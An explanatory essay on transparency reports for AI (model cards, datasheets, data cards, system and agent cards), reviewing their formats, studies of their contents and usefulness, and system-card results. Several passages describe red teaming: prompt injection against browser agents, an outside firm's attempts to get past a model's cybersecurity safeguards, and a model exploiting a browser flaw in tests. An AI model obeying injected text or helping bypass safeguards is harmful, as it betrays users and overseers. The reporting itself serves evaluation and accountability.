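# Model cards, data cards and system cards for large language models: what transparency reports should describe

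## What transparency artefacts are and what they describe

A transparency artefact is a structured document in which the makers of an AI model, dataset or system tell outsiders how they built and tested it and what uses they intended. The best-known kind is the model card, a report on one trained model. *Data Cards* (Pushkarna, Zaldivar and Kjartansson, 2022) uses "transparency artifacts" as the common name for model cards and the equivalent documents about data. *AI System Disclosures* (2024), from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), also groups datasheets, model cards and system cards together.

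Transparency artefacts borrow an idea from electronics, where every capacitor comes with a datasheet listing its operating characteristics and test results. Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018) proposed the same for training data in *Datasheets for Datasets*. One of the failures they had in mind involved three commercial programs that classified people by gender. The programs were almost always right about lighter-skinned men, but their error rates for darker-skinned women were as high as 33%. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed a similar document for models in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*. They objected that such errors came to light only after the models were in use and the people affected spoke up. An artefact should reveal these errors earlier, while people are still deciding whether to use the model or dataset. However, it is still the maker's own statement, and Gebru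 and colleagues say explicitly that a datasheet does not prove what a dataset contains.

### Who reads them

Few readers of a model's card repeat the tests it reports. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) observe in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* that people deciding whether to adopt a model commonly rely on the results in its card, partly because this takes no computing power.

A downstream developer, meaning someone who builds an application on another company's model, must decide whether the model suits the job and then how to adapt it, with further training, written instructions or extra rules around it. A buyer compares candidate models. Arnold, Bellamy and colleagues at IBM pointed out in *FactSheets* (2018) that data scientists build AI services, while the customers are mostly software developers without that expertise. They wanted something as standard as an energy-efficiency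 label to help those customers. A regulator decides whether a rule applies or an inquiry is needed. Reuel and colleagues note that under Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, benchmark results help to identify models that pose systemic risk. A researcher may use a datasheet to reconstruct a dataset that its owner has not released.

People affected by a model they did not choose, such as rejected job applicants, are the hardest to serve. Mitchell and colleagues hoped they could use a model card to pursue remedies. *AI Transparency in the Age of LLMs* (Liao and Wortman Vaughan, 2023) adds the example of a public figure worried about how an AI search engine presents their life.

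Designers disagree on whether one document can serve everybody. Meta's *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work* (2022) presented a format that the company hoped both experts and nonexperts would understand. After trying out prototypes at Google, Pushkarna and colleagues chose to restrict data cards to readers with access to technical expertise, and they want separate documents for people who only use the finished product. Their plan looks more workable, because an error rate for each language helps a buyer choose, while a rejected applicant needs to know who made the decision and where to appeal.

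### One snapshot in four uses

People rarely use a model on its own, so readers need to know what a report covers. A model is a trained network, which consists of a very large set of numbers called weights. Training changes these numbers, and developers save versions along the way. Each fixed version is a snapshot. A system is a model together with everything that shapes its behaviour in use, such as instructions, filters and tools. A product is a system that someone offers to users under a name. An agent is a system in which the model chooses and carries out actions through tools with limited human involvement. Reuel and colleagues distinguish models from systems in much the same way, describing a system as a model situated in an application and a model as the component considered apart from any deployment.

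For example, a single model snapshot could have four uses. In each, someone writes that a pair of shoes arrived damaged and asks for a refund.

The first is a direct programming interface, or API, through which one program calls another over the internet. A programmer's software sends the complaint to the snapshot and gets text back. Without instructions from the programmer, the reply is general advice about refunds. When a developer keeps the weights private, this is about as close as an outsider gets to the model itself, though filters may still sit between the two.

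A plain chat application adds the developer's system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user writes anything. It may also add filters, web search and a memory of earlier conversations. Through these additions, the developer's product team shapes the tone and caution of the advice the user gets, and influences what the model will refuse.

A shoe retailer that deploys a customer-service assistant writes the system prompt, which contains its refund policy and a list of subjects to avoid, and may also connect its order records. A wrong answer can then mislead a customer about what the shop owes. Liao and Wortman Vaughan stress that the party adapting a model is often not the party that built it, and may have access only through an API. Responsibility for reporting is therefore split between the snapshot's developer, which cannot report on the retailer's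 prompt, and the retailer, which cannot report on the training data.

A browser agent goes to the shop's website, logs in and files the claim. It needs a scaffold, the software that lets a model plan, call tools and act over many steps. A mistake may cancel an order or make an unwanted purchase. The agent also reads pages written by strangers, which may contain text designed to redirect it, an attack known as prompt injection.

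The border of "agent" is less tidy than the four cases suggest. Casper, Bailey and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Agent Index*, found no widely accepted definition and worked with four properties that a system can have to a greater or lesser degree:

- it can reach a goal without precise instructions on how to do so;
- its actions affect the world with little or no human mediation;
- it acts as if in pursuit of an objective;
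- it plans and carries out long sequences of steps.

That test excluded many customer-service systems that are called "agentic". It would probably also exclude the retailer's assistant, at least until the retailer lets it pay refunds on its own. The assistant would then affect the world directly, while still doing very little planning.

Developers can measure how much a model's surroundings affect its behaviour. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which have identical weights but different safeguards, the filters and access rules that a developer adds to prevent harmful use. Fable is on general release, while vetted users get Mythos with some of the restrictions relaxed. Anthropic sent the model harmful requests in seven languages across 16 areas of its usage policy and measured the share of responses that did not help with the harm. This share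 was 94.67% through the API without a system prompt and 99.53% on the chat application claude.ai with a near-final version of its system prompt, which means the model failed on about one request in 19 and one in 213, respectively. Neither test included the real-time monitoring that Anthropic adds in production.

The ranking of models changes too. Fable 5.1 had the lowest score of the five Claude models compared on the bare API, but on claude.ai it came second of four, 0.01 percentage points behind the leader. The API results are more relevant to a programmer, and the claude.ai results to a buyer of chat subscriptions. Neither test used the shoe retailer's own prompt, so neither figure necessarily applies to its use of the model.

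### Kinds of test

Most of the numbers in these documents come from benchmarks. Reuel and colleagues use "evaluation" for any systematic assessment of a model's behaviour in context, and "benchmark" for a standard set of data, tasks and metrics that makes evaluations comparable across models and over time. The Virology Capabilities Test, for instance, consists of multiple-choice questions about virology that include images. Human experts averaged 0.221 on it, and Anthropic reports 0.58 for Mythos 5.1. These scores compare performance in answering questions, which is quite different from doing laboratory work.

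In expert red teaming, specialists try to make a model fail or give dangerous help. Anthropic asked experts in biology and chemistry to develop catastrophic scenarios with Mythos 5.1 and rate its help from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks and simple web searches) to 4 (rare insight comparable to that of a world-leading expert). The biologists' median rating was 2. Two of the chemists thought the model was comparable to a knowledgeable expert, and another gave it 0. Red teaming can reveal problems that nobody had thought to write test questions about, but the ratings are opinions, and one dissenter matters a lot in a panel this small.

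An uplift trial measures the model's effect, instead of relying on opinion, by comparing the results of people who attempt a task with the model and people who attempt it without. A study can resemble an uplift trial but lack the group without the model. In one exercise that Anthropic reports, five PhD-level biologists, each paired with a specialist in using language models, had 16 hours to devise a defence against an engineered crop disease. Two teams included experts in plant disease and three had general microbiologists. The graders could not reliably tell the experts' submissions from the generalists', which is evidence about how far a generalist with the model can catch up with a specialist. Seven of nine participants also judged the task impossible without the model, but the exercise did not test this because every team had the model.

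In automated evaluation, software runs and scores the test. This is simplest when success produces a result that a program can check. In Anthropic's Firefox test, for example, the model has to exploit a flaw in the browser's code to copy a secret into another directory, which Mythos 5.1 did in 245 of 250 attempts. Open-ended text is harder to score automatically because, as Liao and Wortman Vaughan explain, matching an answer against a reference works for classification, but a good summary or piece of advice can take many forms. Human raters can score such text, but they are expensive, and researchers have no settled practice for what the raters should judge.

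Developers often have another model do the grading. ExploitGym, a public benchmark of 869 real software vulnerabilities, combines this with an automatic check. A program checks whether the AI agent has captured a secret, and a model then reads the record of the attempt to judge whether the agent used the intended flaw or a different one. In Anthropic's runs, however, the judge was the same model that was taking the test. Two safeguards reduce the risk of circularity: the benchmark's designers had checked the judging method against attempts audited by experts, and the secret is hard to fake. Using the same model would be much more worrying if its judgment were the whole score, since it may well miss the same problems when grading as when taking the test.

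These categories overlap. Most benchmarks run automatically, and software can also do red teaming. Anthropic, for example, has one model attack another for up to 400 calls, and the attacker can return to an earlier point in the conversation and try again. Two results in the same document may also come from different snapshots of the model. Anthropic ran the harmful-request test on the final version, but its biology and chemistry red teamers generally used an earlier "helpful-only" version without the training to refuse, because refusals would have hidden the model's knowledge.

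### Who runs the test

First-party evaluation is testing by the developer, and third-party evaluation is testing by an outside body. Other industries use both. Arnold and colleagues modelled their format on the supplier's declaration of conformity, an often voluntary document in which suppliers report their own tests. They contrasted it with mandatory certification, which requires outside testing. American manufacturers, for example, can self-certify many consumer products but must have children's products tested by an accepted laboratory.

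Arnold and colleagues did not want suppliers to choose their own metrics and test conditions, since a supplier may choose flattering ones. They proposed specifying each test precisely enough for customers to reproduce it, which would avoid the burden of third-party testing. Customers can reproduce a benchmark run on a public API, but not a test that relies on a panel of weapons specialists or on a helpful-only snapshot that no customer can obtain.

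Many cases mix first-party and third-party evaluation. Reuel and colleagues found 20 sources in which a developer published results for its own model alongside results for rivals' models, and they counted the results for its own model as first-party and the rest as third-party. Contracted testing is harder to classify. Anthropic ran most of its evaluations in-house but also hired outside firms, including Trajectory Labs, which spent about 74 hours and made more than 6,500 requests trying to get past Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards. The firm obtained no complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone and reported 11 possible breaks. Anthropic's document explains why one of the 11 was permitted work and why the other ten consisted of requests its policy allows. The outside firm did the testing, but Anthropic paid for it, interpreted the results and published them.

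### The main formats

The formats differ first in what they describe. Datasheets and data cards describe a dataset. A model card describes a trained model, and Mitchell and colleagues envisioned it as one or two pages long. FactSheets describe a service that customers reach through an API. Arnold and colleagues use the example of speech translation, which may run separate models for transcription, translation and speech synthesis in sequence. They argue that a service can be unsafe even when each component is safe, and that a safe service may contain unsafe components.

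*System-Level Transparency of Machine Learning*, by Procope, Cheema and colleagues, which Meta published in February 2022, proposed a system card with a diagram of all the system's parts (including human review and ordinary software), links to a model card for each model, and a worked example. Meta noted in its announcement that the same image classifier might be used both to catch harmful posts and to recommend pleasant ones. Its pilot card covered the ranking of the Instagram feed. The term "system card" has since been extended to reports mainly about one model, such as Anthropic's, which runs to more than 200 pages and includes some results for particular products.

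"Agent card" has more than one meaning. Casper and colleagues use it for a 33-field record of a deployed agent, which they filled in from public information and then sent to the developer for correction. *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026) proposes cards for a company's own inventory of agents, covering each agent's tools, degree of autonomy and access limits. In the Agent2Agent protocol, Google defines the agent card as a machine-readable file that lists an agent's identity, skills, address and login requirements, so that other software can find the agent and send it work. *We Have All the Cards* (2026) warns that even an authentic, correctly signed Agent2Agent card may contain false claims about the agent's abilities. The table leaves out Agent2Agent cards because they are closer to directory entries than to transparency artefacts.

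| Format | Year | Authors | Object described |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datasheet | 2018 (journal version 2021) | Gebru and colleagues | A dataset |
| FactSheet | 2018 (journal version 2019) | Arnold and colleagues, IBM | An AI service, possibly with several models inside |
| Model card | 2018 (conference version 2019) | Mitchell and colleagues, mostly Google | A trained model |
| Data card | 2022 | Pushkarna and colleagues, Google | A dataset, over its whole life cycle |
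| System card | 2022 | Procope and colleagues, Meta | Several models and other components working together |
| Agent card | 2025 | Casper and colleagues, MIT and other universities | A deployed agent, with its model, tools, safeguards and developer |

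## What model cards are for and how well they work

Mitchell and colleagues designed the model card mainly to help people choose a model that suits their purpose. They also wanted cards to show when a model works much worse for some groups of people than for others, and they hoped writing a card would make developers think harder about such problems. Many developers have since published cards, and researchers have studied what those cards contain and whether they make a difference.

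### The nine sections

The proposal divides a card into nine sections. The table shows what goes into each, with entries from one of the paper's two sample cards, which describes a program that detects smiles in photographs.

| Section | What the developer records | Entry for the smile detector |
|---|---|---|
| Model details | Maker, date, version, type, licence, contact | Researchers at Google and the University of Toronto, 2018, version 1, a neural network |
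| Intended use | Main uses and users, and uses to avoid | Adding cartoon smiles, finding happy photos, describing images to blind people; not for judging emotions |
| Factors | Groups, equipment and surroundings that may affect performance | Gender, age, race, skin type, camera, lighting, humidity; results for gender and age only |
| Metrics | Measures of performance, thresholds, uncertainty | Four error rates, with 95% confidence intervals |
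| Evaluation data | Test datasets and the reasons for choosing them | Test portion of CelebA, a public set of celebrity photographs |
| Training data | The same details, where the developer can share them | Training portion of CelebA |
| Quantitative analyses | Results for each group and for combinations of groups | Error rates by age, by gender and by both together |
| Ethical considerations | Sensitive data, risks, steps taken to reduce them | The faces belong to public figures |
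| Caveats and recommendations | Any remaining concerns | No labels for race or skin type; only two gender categories |

Of the four error rates, the false positive rate is the share of unsmiling faces that the program labels as smiling, and the false negative rate is the share of smiling faces that it misses. The false discovery rate is the share of its "smiling" labels that are wrong, and the false omission rate is the share of its "not smiling" labels that are wrong. Which rate matters most depends on the use. Mitchell and colleagues give the example of surveillance, where the operators want few false negatives, so that they miss nobody, while the people being watched want few false positives. The researchers recommend that developers list all four rates and explain which ones they prioritized.

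The smile detector had a much higher false discovery rate for older men than for any other group, so many of the older men it labelled as smiling were not. It also missed more real smiles for men overall than for women. Mitchell and colleagues concluded that it would suit an application that picks out fun moments from a photo collection, but perhaps not one with a diverse audience. They also expected race and skin type to matter, but CelebA has no labels for either, so they could only list the missing labels as a caveat.

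Their other sample card compares two versions of a classifier from Perspective API, a service that scores how toxic an online comment is. Version 1 did badly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", as some users had already found. By version 5 the team had worked on the bias, and the results were much more even. This is a good argument for writing a new card with every release, though the test comments were synthetic. Researchers made them by inserting identity terms into templates, and Mitchell and colleagues warn that such comments cover only a small set of very specific sentences.

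Mitchell and colleagues wrote that a model card's accuracy relies on the integrity of its creators, and they doubted that standardisation could prevent misleading results in the near term. They therefore wanted outside audits and adversarial testing as well.

### Why overall accuracy is not enough

Suppose a company tests a speech-recognition model on 1,000 users. The model is right for 873 of the 900 users who speak the majority dialect (97%) and 77 of the 100 who speak another dialect (77%). Its overall accuracy is 950 out of 1,000, or 95%.

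A buyer who sees only the 95% overall accuracy cannot tell that the error rate is 3% for one group and 23% for the other. Speakers of the second dialect are a tenth of the users but get 23 of the 50 errors. A rival model that was right for 94% of both groups would rank slightly lower on overall accuracy, although many buyers would prefer it.

Results for small groups are less certain, which is why Mitchell and colleagues ask for confidence intervals. With 900 users, a score of 97% is compatible with a true accuracy of about 96% to 98%. With 100 users, a score of 77% is compatible with anything from about 69% to 85%.

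The problem gets worse for combinations of groups, which Mitchell and colleagues also want developers to report. As an example of why combinations matter, they cite a failed 1976 lawsuit in which Emma DeGraffenreid argued that General Motors discriminated against Black women. The judges noted that the company hired many women as secretaries and many Black people for its factories, but the secretaries were white women and the factory workers were Black men. Tables by sex and by race would both have looked fine, and only a table of the combinations would have shown the disparity. But if a test includes only ten people from some combination, a buyer can learn almost nothing from their score, so reporting on combinations requires a much larger test set.

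### An easy case: one task and clear errors

The format works best for a model with a single task. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a card for a classifier that estimates whether an image is child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Platforms need such classifiers to catch new abuse images, because comparing uploads with digital fingerprints of earlier images only catches known ones. OpenAI's card has sections on architecture, data, training, performance by demographic group, intended uses and known limitations, close to the list Mitchell and colleagues drew up.

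Mitchell, Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues welcome the card in a commentary, *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026). They explain that platforms have relied on fewer than a handful of opaque classifiers for this work. They value the card because safety teams need to know how well a classifier works to set its detection threshold and decide when a person should review an image. One of the five writers, Camille François, is not entirely disinterested, because she works at ROOST, an organisation whose free review software supported OpenAI's classifier from its launch.

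The writers also highlight the card's worst result. The classifier's main signal caught about 61.3% of the abuse images tagged as showing Black children, against 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups, so its miss rate was two and a half to four times as high. If the test images resemble real ones, abuse of Black children is more likely to go undetected. A safety team that knows this can lower the threshold and accept more false alarms, or send more images to human reviewers. OpenAI can look for the cause and retrain the classifier, and Rodriguez and colleagues say people should expect it to show improvement.

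ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) praises OpenAI for reporting that the classifier is weaker on images of the youngest children and that nobody has yet tested it on video. It also highlights the card's explanation of why precision, the share of flags that are correct, can differ greatly between a test set and real traffic. Suppose, for example, that a classifier catches 90% of abusive images and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. On a test set of 500 abusive and 500 harmless images, it raises 450 correct flags and 5 false ones, so about 99% of its flags are correct. On a platform where one upload in 10,000 is abusive, a million uploads produce 90 correct flags and 9,999 false ones, so fewer than 1% are correct. A team that planned its staffing from the test-set result would have far too few reviewers.

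Results from real traffic are therefore especially useful. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026), OpenAI estimated that the new classifier would flag 48% fewer user-uploaded images than its existing tool while finding about as many abusive ones. This would roughly halve reviewers' work. Among early users, reviewers at fal confirmed 72% of the classifier's high-confidence flags as previously unknown abuse material, and invideo AI reported that one flagged case in four led to a ban. These figures measure different outcomes on different platforms, so another company may not see similar results.

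Even in this easy case, the card can so far help only organisations that have already decided to use OpenAI's classifier, not those still choosing one. Rodriguez and colleagues point out that no other developer of such tools publishes a card, so a rival's results for Black children could be better or worse.

### A hard case: a general language model

In the smile detector's card, the intended use determines most of what follows, including which people the program will analyze, which mistakes will hurt them and which test data is suitable. Mitchell and colleagues say that the groups to report on depend on the intended use and the setting, and that the metrics should suit the model's structure and intended use. They also let developers define that use as broadly or narrowly as they like. Developers of a general language model define it so broadly that it no longer determines which people, mistakes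 or test data the card should cover.

Suppose that a retailer uses a large language model to answer complaints, a clinic uses the same model to summarise patients' notes, and a landlord uses it to compare tenants' applications. For the retailer, the relevant groups are customers who write in different languages or with different levels of fluency. For the clinic, they are patients, who don't use the model themselves but whose notes may describe them differently according to their age or sex. The landlord's applicants may face discrimination because of their race, a disability or having children. No single list of groups covers all three uses, and the developer may not know that the landlord is using the model.

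The meaning of "error" is just as unstable. A photograph either shows a smile or does not, once people have agreed on how to label it. A language model can state a falsehood, leave out something important, take the wrong tone or refuse a reasonable request. An invented detail is a serious mistake in a patient's summary but may be what a novelist wants. Refusing to state the maximum dose of a drug is unhelpful to a nurse but may be right when the person asking seems to be in danger. To calculate an error rate, the developer must also decide which requests to count, and there is no natural sample of the millions that people might make.

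Language systems built for narrower tasks are easier to report on. Mitchell and colleagues suggest comparing across groups how well a translation system translates, or how often a speech-recognition system gets words wrong. The developer of a general model can do the same by choosing particular tasks and reporting on each, which partly explains why some current reports run to hundreds of pages. Each result may be clear, but a reader with a different task still has to guess how far it applies.

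Downstream developers will most likely need to run their own tests of safety, fairness and privacy, according to *Improving Governance Outcomes Through AI Documentation* (Winecoff and Bogen, 2024), a study for the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil-rights nonprofit. One reason is that a model's protections against harmful output may fail once someone trains it further for a new task. The study also calls for more research on how to describe the uncertainties of general models without overwhelming readers with detail. Some sections of the model card still work fairly well for language models, which also have a maker, a version, a licence and training data. The sections on intended use, factors, metrics and results by group work less well, although they were the main point of the original model card proposal.

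### What developers put in their cards

*What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) examined all 74,970 models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. The data are from October 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT. Only 32,111 of the models (43%) had cards, but these accounted for 90.5% of downloads. The researchers used software to detect each section of the cards by its keywords.

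| Section | Share of all 32,111 cards | Share of the 100 cards for the most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Developers mostly described how they had made the model, and much less often how well it worked or where it failed. Training sections were becoming more common, while limitations and evaluation sections were becoming rarer. When developers did report results, they tended to give one figure for the whole test set, a practice Mitchell and colleagues had set out to change. Two model-building tools had automatically generated 542 of the 639 environmental sections, and a language model can now draft the rest of a card automatically too.

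The 43% is an overestimate, because Liang and colleagues counted every model's "readme" file, the usual introductory note for software. Hugging Face displays this file under the heading "Model card" whatever it contains. In *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation*, Bhat, Coursey and colleagues (2023) read a smaller sample by hand. It had 50 cards from Hugging Face, 24 from the code-sharing site GitHub, 28 from companies, and 30 GitHub documents that did not mention model cards. They checked each of the 132 documents against 22 yes-or-no questions based on the original proposal.

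Only four of the 22 kinds of information appeared in more than half of the documents. About 32% described uses to avoid, and 35% discussed ethics or bias at all. Fewer than 10% explained how the developers had dealt with an ethical problem, and fewer than 10% supported the discussion with measurements. The Hugging Face cards were on average about as informative as the GitHub documents that never mentioned model cards, so calling a document a model card seems to have made little difference by itself. Companies did better, as did developers who had voluntarily adopted the format on GitHub.

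These percentages overstate the quality of the documents, because Bhat and colleagues counted whether a topic appeared, not whether the information was right or sufficient. One card described its model as a "Dutch pre-trained BERT model" (BERT is an early language model from Google). This counted as a description of the intended input, even though it left out whether the model could handle, for example, social media posts as well as news. By contrast, Nvidia's card for a program that detects people in images listed limits that a buyer can check a camera against: the program might fail on objects smaller than 10 by 10 pixels, on objects more than 20% hidden, and in the dark.

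Winecoff and Bogen offer several explanations for the thin results. Employers rarely reward good documentation unless a regulator or client demands it, and the people who write it often don't benefit from it. Some developers feel unqualified to speculate about how others might use a model. Some worry that listing ethical concerns could cause legal or public-relations trouble, and others that it would give readers a false sense of security. Better instructions would not remove most of these obstacles.

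### Whether a card changes anyone's behaviour

Winecoff and Bogen reviewed 37 proposed formats for documenting AI and 21 papers with evidence on how documentation works in practice. Only eight of the 37 proposals included empirical evidence. They identified four ways documentation might improve how people build and use AI: it could inform the people who adopt a model, help different teams work together, prompt developers to think about ethics, and encourage better working habits.

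Liang and colleagues tried to measure how model cards affect people who adopt models. One of them, a Hugging Face employee, wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had no card or a very short one. Each card was roughly 600 words long and took about 40 minutes to write. The team uploaded the cards in two batches a week apart. They compared weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after, and did the same for 92 similar models that received no new card. Downloads of the 26 models in the first batch rose by 2.2%, compared with 2.4% in the comparison group. Downloads of the 16 models in the second batch rose by 29.0%, with a confidence interval from 10.6% to 47.5%, while the comparison group showed no significant change.

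The researchers suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the first batch. This is not very convincing, because Thanksgiving fell on 24 November 2022, within three weeks of both uploads, so it could have affected both batches. With so few models, a handful of unusual ones could also account for the difference. More fundamentally, download counts do not measure whether people chose well. If a hospital decided not to use an unsuitable model after reading its card, the card would have been useful, but the model would have had one fewer download.

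A study that Winecoff and Bogen describe comes closer to measuring the quality of decisions, although it concerned documentation of a dataset. A researcher gave 23 practitioners a scenario and a dataset, and gave some of them the dataset's documentation too. Those who had it were more likely to notice ethical problems without prompting, though many of the others noticed the problems once the researcher pressed them. Both groups struggled to plan how to deal with the problems they noticed.

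The evidence on developers' own reflection is similarly modest. Bhat and colleagues built DocML, an add-on for a program in which data scientists write and run code. It displays the sections of a model card beside the code, explains what belongs in each, links to good examples and warns the user about empty sections. The researchers randomly assigned 16 people to work with or without it. Everyone first learned about model cards and then received an incomplete one. The researchers had deliberately made it inconsistent with the code in three places, but didn't tell the participants. In two tasks of about 20 minutes each, participants had to choose a model, build another and update the documentation.

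Three of the eight people with DocML wrote something about ethics, compared with none of the eight without it. This result is suggestive at best, because if three of the 16 would have written about ethics anyway, there was a one in ten chance that all three would be in the DocML group. DocML did not make the cards more accurate, as the group with it corrected nine inconsistencies in total and the group without it corrected ten. Prompts may well influence which subjects developers write about, but someone still has to check the cards for accuracy.

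Documentation may help teams work together mainly by starting conversations. Winecoff and Bogen report that many practitioners skim a document and then arrange a meeting, and that designers often prefer to ask the data scientists directly. This works inside one company, but a small business that rents a language model over the internet usually has nobody to ask, so it needs a complete document. Winecoff and Bogen find more support for the idea that documentation improves working habits, for example by making developers justify their choices, though they warn that poor documentation can make those habits worse. In some studies, practitioners had copied text from an earlier project that described a different system.

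All this supports an old objection to disclosure, that publishing a weakness changes little unless some reader can act on it. In another study that Winecoff and Bogen cite, a significant proportion of non-technical practitioners who used documentation to assess a model's risks could not identify the model's basic purpose. Readers who do understand may lack the authority to change anything. An ethnographic study found that business demands largely determined how one organisation documented its data, whatever its staff believed. The people with most at stake, such as the children in the images that OpenAI's classifier misses, may never see the card.

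Defenders of model cards reply that a few capable readers are enough. Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* argues that a safety team that knows where its classifier is weak can add other safeguards or send difficult images to human reviewers. It also says cards spread elsewhere in AI because hundreds of models were competing for developers, who wanted reliable information before choosing, so transparency became an advantage. Rodriguez and colleagues add that greater transparency has reduced racial bias in other areas of image recognition. In that case, the people affected benefited without reading anything, because the companies that made the models responded.

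The reply is persuasive where customers have alternatives and care about the answer. ROOST is trying to create such pressure by giving every outside tool in its software a place for a model card, which stays visibly empty if the vendor has not supplied one. But some developers leave fields empty anyway. CompVis' *Model Card for stable-diffusion-safety-checker*, which describes a filter for sexual images, has "More information needed" in the fields for its developer and its licence. In child safety, customers will be able to press vendors about the gap in detection rates for Black children once a second vendor also publishes its rates by race.

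## What data cards and datasheets record about training data

When a model works worse for some people than for others, developers often look for the cause in its training data. Model cards describe that data only briefly. Datasheets and data cards give more detail, and a dataset's creators can write one before anyone trains a model on it. Neither can replace a model card, because a description of a dataset cannot show how any particular model will behave. Developers may use the same dataset to train many models, and a language model learns from many datasets.

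### Datasheets: seven groups of questions

Gebru and colleagues wrote about 50 questions for the creators of a dataset, in seven groups that roughly follow its life:

- motivation: who created the dataset, for what purpose and with whose money;
- composition: what each item is, how many there are, what errors they contain and whether they could identify anyone;
- collection: how and when the creators got the data, whom they paid to help, and whether the people described in it knew and consented;
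- preprocessing, cleaning and labelling: what the creators changed and whether they kept the raw data;
- uses: what people have done with the dataset, what else it might suit and what it should not be used for;
- distribution: who can get it, and under what licence;
- maintenance: who corrects errors, and what happens to old versions.

"Datasheets for Datasets" advises creators to read all the questions before collecting data, while they can still change their plans. It also opposes automating the answers, because the questions are meant to make creators think about what they are doing.

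An early draft had a separate section on legal and ethical matters. Product teams at two large American technology companies tended to avoid it, so the researchers moved its questions into the other sections. After consulting lawyers, they also replaced questions about compliance with factual ones. For example, a dataset's creator has to explain how people gave their consent, but does not have to declare that the dataset is lawful.

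### Data cards: three levels of detail

Pushkarna and colleagues developed data cards with 12 teams, who produced 22 cards. Their template covers 31 themes, each with questions at three levels of detail arranged from left to right across the page.

"Telescopes" are general questions that apply to many datasets, such as whether the data includes sensitive facts about people. "Periscopes" cover specifics, such as which of those facts the creators collected on purpose and which a user could work out from the rest of the data. "Microscopes" cover the reasons for decisions, such as why the creators included people's race and how that might affect the use of the data. Telescopes are the easiest to answer and the least useful. Software can answer many periscopes, because the answers are often counts and statistics. Microscopes are the hardest, because someone has to put unwritten knowledge into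 words, but readers need the answers to judge risks.

A datasheet is mainly meant to make creators reflect on their dataset and to give users a full account of it. A data card summarizes a dataset so that readers with different levels of expertise can find what they need and a large company can compare its datasets. Pushkarna and colleagues see data cards as a complement to longer documents such as datasheets.

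### An example with 10,000 items

Suppose that an online shop has collected 10,000 customer complaints and labelled each with its cause, in order to train a program that sends complaints to the right department. Part of its data card might look like this:

| Theme | Telescope | Periscope | Microscope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | Text in English and Spanish | 8,000 English and 2,000 Spanish complaints, January to June 2026 | The shop wanted recent complaints, so the Christmas season is missing |
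| Personal data | Yes | Software removed names and addresses; staff found 12 that it had missed in a sample of 500 complaints | The shop kept order dates to study delays, so its own staff could still identify customers |
| Labels | Damaged, late, wrong item, other | Two people agreed on 93% of the English labels and 78% of the Spanish ones; a third settled the rest | Only one of the two spoke fluent Spanish |
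| Uses | Sorting complaints | One program trained so far | Unsuitable for detecting dishonest customers, because nobody checked whether the complaints were true |

The two people agreed on 9,000 of the 10,000 labels, so a brief description might report 90% agreement and hide the problem with the Spanish labels. The periscope shows the problem and the microscope gives its likely cause, which suggests having a second fluent speaker relabel 2,000 complaints.

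In practice, cards are often less informative. Some of the teams that Pushkarna and colleagues observed copied the card of a similar dataset, including answers that were wrong for their own. Others wrote "N/A" when unsure. *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (2025) reports that creators of public datasets filled in the sections on uses and motivation most fully, and those on collection and processing least.

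### The same fields for a language model

Developers of language models count text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A person reading 300 tokens a minute without a break would need more than 60,000 years to read 10 trillion tokens. Nobody can check every item in a dataset that large, so developers have to rely on software, samples or totals for many of their answers about it. The table shows what a developer could reasonably answer for the main kinds of data, whether or not it chooses to publish the answer.

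| Field | Web pages | Licensed data | Data from the developer's users | Text written by models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size and cleaning methods | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Immediate source | In aggregate, by website | Yes, if the contract allows it | In aggregate, by product | Yes, by model |
| Original writers | Hardly at all | In aggregate, with the supplier's help | In aggregate | Hardly at all |
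| Notice and consent | Hardly at all, apart from opt-outs | Yes for the seller, less often for each writer | Yes for notices and settings | Hardly at all |
| Errors | In aggregate, from samples | In aggregate, from samples | In aggregate, from samples | Yes where software can check, as with code; otherwise in aggregate |

Web pages are the hardest to document. A developer can list the websites its crawler (a program that visits and copies pages) collected from and estimate how much of the text is in each language. But Gebru and colleagues point out that people who scrape websites often cannot ask the writers for consent or learn their age, sex or race. Sometimes demographic totals for the group are available instead. For example, a well-known collection of emails from the company Enron has no demographic details for each employee, but there are figures for the whole workforce.

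Licensed data comes with a contract, so the developer knows who supplied it and what it cost. A publisher's consent does not mean each journalist agreed or got a share of the money. For user data, the developer knows which products the data came from and what notice it gave users, but publishing sample conversations would probably expose its customers.

When training data includes text written by a model, the developer can easily record which model wrote it and what instructions it was given. But that model was itself trained on data, which may include web pages by unknown writers. If its developer has published little about that data, the documentation of every model trained on its output will have the same gaps.

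### How much companies disclose

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) measured how much 13 companies disclose about their flagship foundation models, which are large models that people can adapt to many uses. Of its 100 indicators, each worth one point, 34 cover the data, computing power and other resources used to build the model, 30 cover the model and its release, and 36 cover its use and effects.

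The researchers contacted 23 companies, and seven submitted reports. For another six, the researchers compiled reports from public information, with some help from an AI agent. Two researchers independently scored every indicator and agreed 89.4% of the time. Companies could then correct the scores or disclose more, which raised the average score by almost ten points.

The final mean was 40.69, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. IBM scored 95, Writer 72 and AI21 Labs 66. Seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Meta, scored between 26 and 46. Mistral scored 18, and xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Training data accounted for two of the five weakest areas:

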